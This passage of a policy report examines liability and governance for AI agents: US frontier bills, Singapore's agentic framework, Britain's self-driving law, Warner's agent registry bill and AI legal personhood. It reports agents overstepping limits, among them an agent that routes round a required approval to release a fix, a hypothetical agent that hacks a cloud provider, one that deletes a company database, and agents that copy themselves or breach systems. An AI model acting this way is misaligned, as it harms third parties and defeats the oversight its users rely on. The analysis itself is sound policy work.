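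Approval therefore makes most sense for the few models whose failure could do enormous harm, and least for routine updates. Anthropic's chief executive proposed a narrower wait in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much stronger model to help build the next one.

### Who writes the rules

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, which happens when rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. The usual suspicion is that large companies welcome expensive rules because smaller rivals cannot afford them. The thresholds in the American bills weaken that objection, since most of the bills would impose no obligations on a start-up that has never trained a frontier model.

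It is more plausible that large companies will get weak rules that look strict. Officials who don't understand frontier models have to ask the people who build them, and the July FRONTIER Act would have developers base their frameworks partly on accepted industry practice. Anthropic's draft shows how this could happen, with self-certified evaluators, a high bar for blocking a model and no power for officials to tighten the rules later. Amodei's November plan was tougher, with evaluators inside companies and government power to block risky training. The July FRONTIER Act has some protection against capture, since it would bar verifiers with ties to the industry and have a congressional watchdog report on verifiers' independence each year.

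### Federal law against state law

A federal law can displace state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption, and this is one of its main attractions for developers. A company with one serious incident could owe California a report within 15 days and, from January, owe New York another within 72 hours, under slightly different definitions. The sponsors of the July FRONTIER Act wanted a single standard instead of a patchwork of state laws, according to *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The burden of the patchwork is easy to exaggerate, though. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that the California, New York and Illinois laws all centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, so a company that meets the strictest version of each duty will meet most of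 the others.

The June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have displaced state rules on model development for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its sweeping preemption made it worse than no law. The July FRONTIER Act was narrower, targeting SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, but its preemption had no end date. A September Senate draft would override state AI laws while creating a duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

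Preemption is most harmful when the federal law is weak and hard to change. Anthropic's draft combined preemption with a regulator that could not raise standards, so only Congress could have responded to a new danger. The draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Victims' claims are less likely to be preempted. The July FRONTIER Act would have left generally applicable laws in place, which should include negligence and product liability.

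By December, none of the three main bills would displace stronger state laws. Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling". Developers therefore have less reason to support a federal law, since they would have to obey it as well as the state laws. The bills already introduced will lapse in early January, when Democrats, who sponsor most of them, take control of Congress. Any that are reintroduced and passed would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Until a federal law passes, the compulsory American rules for frontier developers will come mainly from California, New York and Illinois.

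## Assigning duties in advance: Singapore's framework and Britain's self-driving law

American rules for frontier developers leave most companies that build or use agents without specific duties. Singapore has published a voluntary list of duties for such companies. Great Britain has written duties into law, but only for self-driving vehicles. Both governments want the parties to know their duties before any harm occurs.

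### Singapore's four dimensions

In January 2026 Singapore launched a guide for organisations that put AI agents to work, including those that buy a finished agent from a vendor. It is the first comprehensive guide of its kind in the world, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement from the country's digital ministry. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government regulator, wrote the guide and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The current version of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) has four parts, which it calls dimensions:

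- assess the risks of a task and limit the agent's powers before using it;
- make humans meaningfully accountable, by dividing up duties and requiring approval for important actions;
- use technical controls, test the agent, release it gradually and keep monitoring it;
- tell users what the agent can do, what data it can reach and what they are responsible for.

On the first dimension, IMDA asks how likely a mistake is and how much harm it could do. An agent that can only read a database is less dangerous than one that can change it, and scheduling a meeting is easier to undo than sending an email. IMDA also prefers access controls to written instructions, because blocking an agent's access to a tool prevents the agent from misusing it.

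One of IMDA's case studies comes from Dayos, a Singapore company that replaced its IT ticketing system with an agent. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it and whether a person could realistically check it. The agent handles about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees, but the case study gives no error rates, so it doesn't show whether Dayos put each type of request in the right tier.

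IMDA also suggests who should do what:

| Party | Suggested duties |
|---|---|
| Senior leaders | Decide what agents may do, what data they may use and who handles problems |
| Product teams | Design, test and monitor the agent, and teach people to use it |
| Cybersecurity teams | Set minimum safeguards and test them by simulating attacks |
| Employees who use the agent | Follow the rules, attend training and report faults |
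| Outside vendors | Disclose the agent's abilities and data handling, and offer logs and narrow access keys, if the customer can get them to agree |

PocketOS would have fared better if everyone had followed this guidance, which calls for access keys with narrow permissions and for approval before permanent deletions. IMDA advises a customer whose vendor lacks the right features to find another product, build one or give the agent a less risky task, which may be all a small company can do.

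Compliance with Singapore's framework is voluntary. In the January version, IMDA wrote that organisations deploying agents, and the humans overseeing them, "remain accountable for the agents' behaviours and actions". A law firm's summary, Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, changes this to "legally accountable". Guidance cannot give a victim a right to sue, so they are legally accountable only to the extent that other law makes them so. Whether the organisation has to pay depends on contracts, negligence law and statutes.

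### Where Singapore's lawyers disagreed

Between March and May 2026, IMDA brought together more than 20 lawyers, academics, officials and company staff, including people from OpenAI, Google and Meta, to discuss how private law applies to agents. IMDA's resulting discussion paper, *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), makes no policy recommendations. Most participants thought contract and negligence law could deal with many cases, with some adaptation. They expected victims to have serious trouble proving their claims, and they could not agree on what should happen when everyone had been careful. Singapore's product liability law is narrow and does not cover losses from AI, so negligence law matters more there than in the EU.

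The group tested the law on an imaginary user, Alice, who asks her agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. She has told the agent to check with her before doing anything sensitive. Her details are in a document held by a cloud company whose service is down for maintenance. The agent hacks the company's servers to get them, which disrupts the service and exposes other customers' files. Some of those customers then suffer identity theft. According to its written reasoning, the agent would normally have asked Alice, but she was asleep and the class might have filled up. Three months after IMDA published this example, Andrew's agent reportedly hacked a real gym's booking system.

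The first difficulty is whether the firm that sold Alice the agent owed the victims a duty of care. Singapore's courts require a close enough relationship between the parties, and a duty to everyone an agent might affect could extend to the whole world. Members of the group disagreed about how much care to expect from model developers. Some would require only general safeguards, because developers cannot anticipate every use, while others argued that developers should do more because they have the most control over the model. The group suggested holding Alice to the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user". That seems fair, since an agent she had to watch all night would be of little use to her.

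Foreseeability is harder. In Singapore too, it is usually enough that the general type of harm was foreseeable. If a trading agent steals from other people's accounts, its owner may not have foreseen the theft but could have foreseen financial loss. But hacking a cloud company is very different from what people expect a personal assistant to do. Some members replied that everyone knows agents behave unpredictably, so everyone who builds or uses one has foreseen and accepted the risk. Taken literally, this would make every kind of harm foreseeable, and the test would no longer limit liability.

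The group also discussed whose knowledge matters when software makes a contract. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault led trading programs to exchange cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. Singapore's highest court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program and upheld the trades. A dissenting judge asked whether any reasonable trader would have recognised the price as a mistake. It is unclear which approach suits an AI agent, whose programmer may never have imagined its choices. The buyer of the unwanted plane ticket would probably lose under either approach, because an ordinary ticket at an ordinary price does not look like a mistake to an airline.

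Finally, members considered strict liability, including a rule under which one party compensates the victim first and then recovers money from others. Supporters liked that victims would not have to work out who was at fault. Opponents worried about unlimited liability and about treating firms that had invested in safeguards the same as firms that hadn't. Possible compromises included capping damages and applying strict liability only to high-risk uses.

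### OpenAI's seven practices

Singapore's lawyers struggled to say what reasonable care requires. In OpenAI's 2023 white paper, Shavit and colleagues had already proposed seven practices that could help define it, and listed open questions about each. They write that the practices might provide a foundation for a legal standard of care but are not one themselves.

| Practice | What it involves | A question left open |
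|---|---|---|
| Suitability testing | The deployer or user checks that the agent can do the task reliably in realistic conditions | How much testing is enough? |
| Approval of actions | A person authorises important actions, and some actions are off limits | Which actions always need approval? |
| Default behaviour | The agent prefers the least disruptive course and asks when it is unsure | What if two defaults conflict? |
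| Legible activity | The user can see a record of the agent's actions and reasoning | Must deployers show the reasoning? |
| Automatic monitoring | A second AI system checks the first | Can it catch a more capable agent? |
| Attributability | Others can trace an agent to its user | How can they verify its identity? |
| Interruptibility | The user can stop the agent safely at any time | Who must make sure this works? |

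Requiring human approval for some agent actions looks ready to become a rule, though nobody has settled on a minimum time for each review. IMDA goes further than the white paper by naming four kinds of action that may need approval: high-stakes actions, irreversible ones, unusual behaviour and anything the user adds. Its examples of irreversible actions include sending communications and making payments. If an office agent sends 200 emails a day, checking each one for 30 seconds takes an hour and 40 minutes. Two-second checks would be much faster but may be worthless. IMDA suggests monitoring how quickly reviewers respond and how often they overrule the agent, but a reviewer who approves 199 emails out of 200 may be careless or may have a good agent. Shavit and colleagues ask whether there should be a minimum review time.

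A rule would also have to specify whether the agent must only ask for approval or must be unable to proceed without an answer. A member of the Singapore group described a real agent that needed the head of engineering to approve a software fix. The head of engineering was off work in another time zone, so the agent found a way round the restriction and released the fix. Even a technical block may not be enough. Shavit and colleagues point out that an agent barred from an action could email a person and persuade them to do it.

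Interruptibility means that the user can switch the agent off, but stopping a task partway can cause problems. If an agent is arranging a meeting for five people and its user stops it after it has invited two, those two will turn up to a meeting that isn't happening. Shavit and colleagues suggest that agents prepare a fallback before they start, such as a message telling the two guests that the meeting may not go ahead. For complicated tasks, the fallback might need an agent of its own. The user should also be able to stop any sub-agents, and the agent should not be able to prevent this. It is still undecided whether a user is at fault for approving an action that has no fallback, and what the agent should do if stopping would be dangerous, as in a medical emergency.

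A stop button also helps only if someone presses it in time. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so only an approval step or a delay would have helped. A standard that required all seven practices for every agent would therefore cost more than one that matched the practices to the task, but the second standard would require someone to decide which practices suit each task.

### What developers disclose voluntarily

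Guidance like Singapore's relies on vendors telling customers how safe their agents are, but the 2025 AI Agent Index (Staufer et al.) suggests that vendors publish little. It looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of 30 widely used agents and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. Developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from their own safety tests, and 23 agents had no public information about testing by outsiders. Only four had a safety report about the agent itself rather than the model it runs on. Such a report matters because much of the danger comes from the tools and permissions that a deployer adds.

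Disclosure varied widely. Claude Code had information in all eight categories, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus each had it in only one. Business agents had the largest gaps, with 66% of their entries empty, compared with 44% for chat products. Organisations following IMDA's guidance are most likely to buy business agents.

Twenty of the agents in the index had a documented way to pause or stop them, but four that could act autonomously had none. Users of Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet could not easily intervene once a task had started.

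A developer with an empty entry may still have done testing. Staufer and colleagues used public information, and a vendor may show its results to a large customer under a confidentiality agreement. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports similar results from another survey, in which AI companies scored an average of 40 out of 100 for transparency, well below the previous year. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is not enough. The evidence supports that conclusion for strangers and small customers, who cannot negotiate private access.

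### Britain's law for self-driving vehicles

Before a self-driving vehicle can go on the road in Britain, someone must disclose information about it and take responsibility for it. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally without a person watching the road. The safety principles used in this test must aim for vehicles to drive at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver.

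Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives. This company must have good financial standing, so the government checks in advance for the judgment-proof problem, where a company can't pay for the harm it causes. If its cars run red lights, regulators can fine it, order it to fix the problem or withdraw the authorisation. Withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured.

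The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. If the car signals for this person to take over, the immunity ends once they have had enough time to do so. The user-in-charge is still responsible for other things, such as insuring the car. The Act requires a licensed operator for journeys with no user-in-charge, such as those in a driverless taxi.

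Compensation comes under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. Suppose a self-driving car breaks a cyclist's leg, causing £40,000 in losses. The car's insurer pays the cyclist, who does not have to prove that anyone was careless, though the payment can be lower if the cyclist was partly to blame. If a faulty software update caused the crash, the insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The insurer still has to establish who was responsible, but it can afford engineers and lawyers, and it may have dozens of similar claims to compare.

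There is little evidence yet about how well this works. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (April 2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, noted that self-driving cars were not yet in use on British roads. That June, the Department for Transport said it aimed to bring the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027, with small pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026. Britain has therefore decided who will be responsible for these vehicles before it has many accidents to learn from.

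### Five levels of autonomy for agents

Interface proposes applying the same principle to AI agents, shifting responsibility from users to developers as users lose control. Its five levels depend on how broad an agent's tasks are, whether the user or the system decides when and how it acts, and how freely it can access outside systems. At levels 1 and 2, an agent does narrow tasks under close supervision and the user is mostly liable. At level 5, it pursues open-ended goals with little supervision and developers bear more of the liability, perhaps strict liability. Users would keep some responsibility at every level, because otherwise they might deploy a highly autonomous agent and blame its developer for the result.

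The brief's summary has responsibility starting to shift at level 3, the middle level, but its main text treats users as still in charge there. This inconsistency matters because many commercial agents combine independent work with occasional approvals. The levels also group the model developer with the firms that build on its model, and the group would often share liability. That would help a harmed third party who needs someone to sue, but it would not settle a dispute between a developer such as Anthropic and a firm such as Cursor that builds on its models.

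A single product can also operate at several levels. Staufer and colleagues use a different five-level scale, based on the user's role, and place ordinary chat at level 1 but "deep research" in the same kind of product at levels 3 to 5. HubSpot's Breeze operates at levels 1 to 3 while a customer designs an agent and at level 5 when the finished agent runs automatically. A court would therefore need a log showing which mode was on at the time of the accident. The question under British law is easier, because it is whether the vehicle was driving itself.

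Interface hopes the levels would encourage developers to add approvals and other controls, but they might also encourage approvals that nobody reads. If adding an approval button moved an agent from level 5 to level 3, the developer could escape much of its liability even if the user clicked "yes" 200 times a day without reading the requests. To prevent this, the level would have to depend on whether users could realistically judge what they were approving.

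### What carries over from cars to agents

A self-driving car has one task, and the careful and competent driver is a familiar standard for judging it. There is no equivalent standard for an agent that might book a gym class and then edit a database. The government could authorise such an agent for each task separately, but the list of tasks would never end. Interface acknowledges that there is no authorisation scheme for agents, and concludes that users must take more care in choosing an agent and developers must provide better information.

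Compulsory insurance is also easier for cars than for AI agents. British drivers already had to carry it, so the 2018 Act could build on existing policies, and number plates let the police check who is insured. Nobody has to register or insure a copy of OpenClaw running on a laptop.

Car accidents are usually obvious too. The cyclist knows when and where a car hit them, but the person removed from the gym waitlist may never learn that an agent was involved. The 2018 Act also covers injury and property damage, not purely financial loss. If the same rules applied to AI agents, they would probably not compensate the buyer of the plane ticket, and PocketOS would have to argue that its deleted data was property.

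The British approach fits better when an agent has a narrow job. A shopping agent, for example, might be allowed to buy only from listed shops and spend at most £200 at a time. A regulator could test it on thousands of typical orders, and the firm selling it could accept responsibility for wrong purchases. The firm's insurer would refund the customer, then claim from the model developer if a faulty update caused the mistake. Customers who switched off the confirmation prompt might have to bear their own losses. If the firm later let the agent buy anywhere, it would need a new authorisation and probably a more expensive policy.

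Some of the duties could apply even to agents that no regulator can test properly. A law could require each company that sells a general-purpose agent to accept responsibility for it publicly, show that it can pay for likely harm and hand over its records after an accident. PocketOS would then have had a company to claim from without first having to settle whether the model or the software around it was at fault. The law would do less for people harmed by an agent that a private person had built from free software.

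## Tying every agent to a responsible person: Warner's registry bill and legal personhood

Under any liability rule, victims get nothing if they cannot find out whose AI agent harmed them. Great Britain makes a named company answer for each self-driving vehicle, and an injured cyclist can use the number plate to find the car's insurer, but AI agents have no equivalent of the plate. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a federal registry of companies that provide agents, and some scholars would go further and let victims sue the agent itself.

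### When nobody knows whose agent it was

*How to Count AIs* opens with a story set in 2030. A user lets Claude speed up a slow home internet connection. Claude makes 17 copies of itself, which consult a service built on GPT and send small, cheap Qwen agents to examine the router and nearby networks. The connection improves, but three months later two FBI agents knock on the door because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. By then the Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the Claude agent that approved the connection.

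Agents can also end up without a clear owner in less dramatic ways. In Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Jordi Weinstock describes agents that finished their task long ago but are still running because nobody switched them off. Pearson writes in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* that several people may have altered an open model or merged it with another, so finding the original developer may not settle who is to blame.

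The Hugging Face breach shows how much legal action depends on identifying who is behind an agent, because the authorities had no defendant until OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, California sued OpenAI on 16 November over this and other alleged attacks, claiming that the company had tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

### Warner's bill

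Warner, a Virginia Democrat, published a draft bill on 29 June 2026. The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Sen. Mark Warner's office, 2026) would cover agents that act for consumers on online platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers. It would require a platform such as Amazon to admit a shopper's chosen agent on the same terms as the shopper, through an interface built for agents. The agent's provider would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

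The registry would list providers, not individual agents. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* reports that providers would have to link each agent to its human operator's identity, but the June text requires only that a platform can verify that a request comes on behalf of a user. Providers could register by vouching for themselves. The FTC or an approved certifier would then have 180 days to evaluate them, so an agent might operate for months before anyone checked it.

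Only the FTC could enforce the draft's duties, and users could complain but not sue. When setting a fine, the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation. Penalties can exceed $50,000 per knowing violation, so a provider whose agents knowingly cheated 1,000 users could in theory owe more than $50 million. But the draft attributes an agent's violations to its provider only when they form "a pattern or practice". A single unwanted plane ticket would not be enough unless the provider had also failed to take reasonable measures to control its agents.

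The bill also doesn't settle who pays for an agent's mistakes. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a good hotel in New York and gets a far more expensive one than expected. The bill doesn't divide that loss among the user, the hotel, the platform and the agent's provider.

The draft would give strangers even less, because its duties protect users, and complaints could come only from users, platforms and providers. It would set up a working group to develop proposals on harm to businesses and the government. The person on the gym waitlist would gain nothing, even if the gym's booking system were large enough to qualify as a platform.

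Warner introduced the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 21 July with no other sponsor, and it went to the Commerce Committee. A Republican objection blocked one of his AI safety bills in the Senate (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Like the other pending bills, the AI AGENT Act will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

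### What a duty of loyalty forbids

A fiduciary must put another person's interests first, as a trustee does for a beneficiary or a lawyer for a client. Fiduciaries owe that person loyalty, so they may not profit at the person's expense, and reasonable care. Warner's draft would impose similar duties on consumer AI agents. An agent would have to follow its user's directions and reasonable expectations, avoid foreseeable harm to the user, and act as carefully as an ordinarily prudent person.

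Suppose a user asks an agent to find the cheapest price for a pair of headphones. One shop sells the pair for $80. Another sells it for $95 and pays the agent's maker a $10 commission. A duty of loyalty forbids the agent from picking the second shop, because the user would pay $15 more so that the maker could earn $10. A human fiduciary can sometimes accept such a payment if the client knows about it and agrees. Under Warner's draft, neither terms of service nor the user's consent could waive the duty, so disclosing the commission in the small print would not excuse the maker.

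The draft bars an agent from benefiting "the custodial user agent" at the user's expense, but the commission goes to the company that made the agent, so the wording needs tidying. The rule on users' reasonable expectations would probably cover the headphones example anyway.

The duty would also apply to a platform's own assistant. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, explains that Amazon would have to make Alexa serve the shopper's interests instead of Amazon's. She expects this to be hard to enforce because an agent often has to guess how a shopper weighs price, quality, status and ethics. If Alexa picks the $95 headphones, Amazon could say it had inferred that the shopper preferred faster delivery, and an investigator might not be able to tell an honest mistake from favouritism.

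Loyalty to the user can also conflict with the interests of other people. Andrew's agent served Andrew's interest in a gym class when it removed somebody else from the waitlist. It broke its duty of loyalty only if Andrew would not have expected or wanted this. A law that made agents more loyal would need a separate duty to respect other people's rights.

### Identifiers, credentials and logs

Tracing an agent requires an identifier, a signed credential showing whom the agent acts for, a log of its actions, and a link from the identifier to a real person or company.

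A credential is a short digital statement that the provider signs with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one character has been changed. In the gym case, the credential might state that provider 112 vouches for agent 4471, which acts for customer 9038 and may book classes until 31 August. The booking site would check the signature, look up provider 112 in the registry and store the credential with the booking. The site would not need Andrew's name. If the agent caused harm, the victim could ask a court to order provider 112 to identify customer 9038.

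The same method can deal with sub-agents that no longer exist. Agent 4471 could use its own key to sign a narrower credential for each sub-agent. Even if a sub-agent existed for only five seconds, any site it dealt with would still hold a chain of signatures leading back to Andrew.

The provider's log supplies the details. If each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one, anyone who checks the log can see whether someone has altered it. Warner's draft would require real-time records of agents' actions but would let users order the records deleted. A user who feared a lawsuit could have evidence erased before the victim asked for it, unless a court order or another law required the provider to keep it.

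Researchers had proposed much of this before Warner's draft. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), led by Alan Chan, proposes giving identifiers to individual running copies of an AI system, which could carry information about the system for those who deal with it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Chan and colleagues, adds tools for tying an agent's actions to a person's legal identity and for reversing actions that go wrong.

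In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on the narrower problem of how companies could use existing identity standards to identify their own agents and control what those agents access. Warner's draft would give NIST 180 days to find or write standards for consumer agents, including credentials that a user can revoke in real time.

*Law at the Speed of AI* argues that such technical standards are not enough, because they can show that an agent exists and has permission to enter a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person had the right to grant the permission. The paper proposes a registry that ties each agent to an identified person or company. Software would check each act against machine-readable legal terms, and revoking those terms would end the agent's authority. This should work well for a $200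 spending limit, but it will be much harder for software to check whether an agent is taking reasonable care.

### How a registry could fail

Registries work best for people who intend to obey the law. A criminal will not register an agent built to steal, and an agent that breaks into a system will not present its credential. In *How to Count AIs*, the agents used default passwords to connect to nearby networks, and a router that accepts a default password does not check whether an agent is registered.

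Ordinary agents could avoid the registry too. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that Warner's bill doesn't address agents that control a user's browser and deal with a website as if they were the user. Perplexity's Comet works this way on Amazon. Platforms could refuse agents from unregistered providers, but only if they could tell those agents apart from human customers.

Registration would cost a company like OpenAI little. But the June text also counts people who run an agent for themselves as providers, so a hobbyist with a copy of OpenClaw would have to register before using it through a large platform's agent interface. If 100,000 people did so and each evaluation took an hour, the evaluations would occupy about 55 full-time staff for a year. Exempting private users would avoid that work, but it would leave out many of the agents that are hardest to trace.

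Privacy is a more serious drawback, because an agent that shops, books medical appointments and answers messages produces a detailed log of someone's life. If the provider keeps the names and websites see only numbers, each website learns less, but one leak at the provider could still expose everything. Connecting a number to a name should therefore normally require a court order.

People may also trust registered agents too much. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a valid access token it had found in an unrelated file. A signature shows which key was used, but not that the right agent used it or that the action was wise. Goodman adds that there is no reliable record yet of an agent's reasons, so a certifier would struggle to verify loyalty. Under Warner's draft, certification would still create a presumption that the agent complied with its duties.

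Goodman also worries that an administration could try to get the registrar to use the registry against a company it disliked. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's authority to fire the heads of independent agencies such as the FTC.

Even so, a registry would be useful if banks, shops and cloud companies gave registered agents more access. Number plates are useful even though thieves put false ones on stolen cars, because they identify most drivers who cause ordinary accidents.

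### Suing the agent itself

A registry can lead the victim to a human, but that person may have been careful or may have no money. *How to Count AIs* therefore proposes the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", a new kind of company that humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. The state would issue it a digital key, and contracts and payments would bind the company only if made with that key. The AI manager holding the key could give other agents limited permissions.

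The best argument for personhood is that the agent may be the party most able to prevent the harm. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), a short version of the same proposal, compares an agent to a Walmart employee who goes rogue. The law holds the employee liable because the employee knows the plan and can choose not to carry it out. An agent needs money and computing power to pursue almost any goal. If a court can take these away after a harmful act, an agent that plans ahead has a reason to avoid such acts, whether or not it is conscious or cares about the law. It also has a reason not to share its key with unreliable sub-agents.

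People may already be able to set up something similar. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2021) credits the law professor Shawn Bayern with showing in 2014 that anyone can give an algorithm legal personhood by putting it in control of a limited liability company.

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, sent Congress a bill in May 2026 to allow companies run entirely by AI. Such a company would have to include "Automatizada" in its name, and its assets would be available to pay for harm its agents caused. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that an AI cannot go to prison and might behave recklessly. In *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026), a statement from his office, Milei replied that victims are better off with assets to claim against than with no protection. He added that if bankruptcy is like death for an AI, as Harari had suggested, AI companies should be more cautious than human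 executives.

Milei's first point is good, but his second depends on an agent valuing its company's survival. An agent that can copy itself into a new company may lose little when the old one goes bankrupt, and an agent that cares only about its current task may not plan that far ahead.

The main objection to personhood is that it could shield the people who profit from liability. Suppose a developer puts a trading agent in a company with $50,000 in assets and withdraws the profits every month. The agent causes $2 million in losses to strangers. If only the company is liable, the victims share $50,000, or 2.5% of what they lost. This is the judgment-proof problem again, except that here the developer has chosen how little the company can pay.

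*How to Count AIs* would leave an A-corp's owners open to liability when they could reasonably have prevented the harm. Limited liability would then protect them mainly in accidents where no human was careless, which negligence law already fails to cover. Werbach, in *Agents, Inc*, suggests offering limited liability as a reward for registering an agent, while keeping veil-piercing available. Veil-piercing lets a court make owners pay a company's debts, usually after they have abused the company form. A legislature could also make insurance a condition of limited liability. With a compulsory $2 million policy, the trading agent's victims would recover their losses in full, and the insurer would have a reason to inspect the agent.

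It is less clear what legal personhood adds once a company has insurance, disclosed owners and traceable agents. The economist Shruti Rajagopalan considers personhood neither necessary nor sufficient. In an abstract included in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), she points out that corporations, Hindu idols, rivers and other nonhuman legal persons have always acted through human officeholders who can be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An AI agent may have no such officeholder.

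The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) reports that under Argentina's bill, even the most autonomous type of company would need a human representative, and a human founder with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. But the bill has no registry of agents, digital keys or disclosure of owners, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog, so a victim might not be able to tell which company's agent had caused the harm. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that, after criticism, the government decided in August to change the provisions on automated companies.

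Other legislatures have moved in the opposite direction. Idaho barred legal personhood for AI in 2022, and Utah did so in 2024. An Ohio bill, HB 469, would do the same and stop AI systems from owning property or managing companies. The Idaho and Utah laws may not prevent Bayern's method, because the legal person under that method is an ordinary company and not the algorithm that controls it. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most autonomous robots might become "electronic persons" liable for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts opposed the idea in an open letter in 2018, and the EU never adopted it.

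### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Weinstock and his colleagues at the Berkman Klein Center sort agents into four classes, using medieval English animal law as their model. One of their sources is the Charter of the Forest of 1217, which required people who kept dogs near some royal forests to have three claws cut from each dog's forefoot so that it could not chase the king's deer. An owner who failed to comply paid three shillings, even if the dog had caught nothing.

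| Class | Danger | Someone answers for it? | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Low | Yes | Air Canada's chatbot | The owner pays for mistakes |
| Pit bull | High | Yes | AI that ranks emergency patients | Closer regulation, with a liable owner |
| Fox | Low | No | Coding agent that attacked a software maintainer | Mostly tolerated |
| Wolf | High | No | Agent that empties a stranger's crypto wallet | Bring it under the rules |

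The examples come from the Harvard Gazette and Farrar. Farrar adds that people who release a harmful open model could still be liable if they acted maliciously or with extreme carelessness.

Weinstock recommends taming uncontrolled agents instead of exterminating them. Society would offer them something they need in return for obeying its rules, much as wolves supposedly became dogs by behaving well at the edge of villages for food. A bank's website could refuse any agent without a digital "collar" naming its owner, and a shop could let an agent without one browse but not buy. Weinstock also suggests considering in advance whether to let ownerless agents incorporate, so that they could sue and be sued.

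The comparison is useful because it allows different rules for a booking assistant and an agent that can move millions of dollars. But it doesn't distinguish between an owner who is hard to find and one who has lost control of an agent. Somebody set up the coding agent that attacked the maintainer, so calling it a fox may mean only that its owner was hard to find, which a registry could fix. Farrar gives the Hugging Face breach as a version of the wolf scenario, but California could still sue OpenAI, which owned the agents even though it had lost control of them.

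Weinstock's offer works for an agent with no owner only if the agent needs what banks, shops and courts provide. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes Anthropic's October 2026 report that AI models may be able to copy themselves without a data centre. An agent running on stolen computing power would not need a bank account. Whoever controlled the machines would have to switch it off, and its victims would need a compensation fund because the agent would have no assets.
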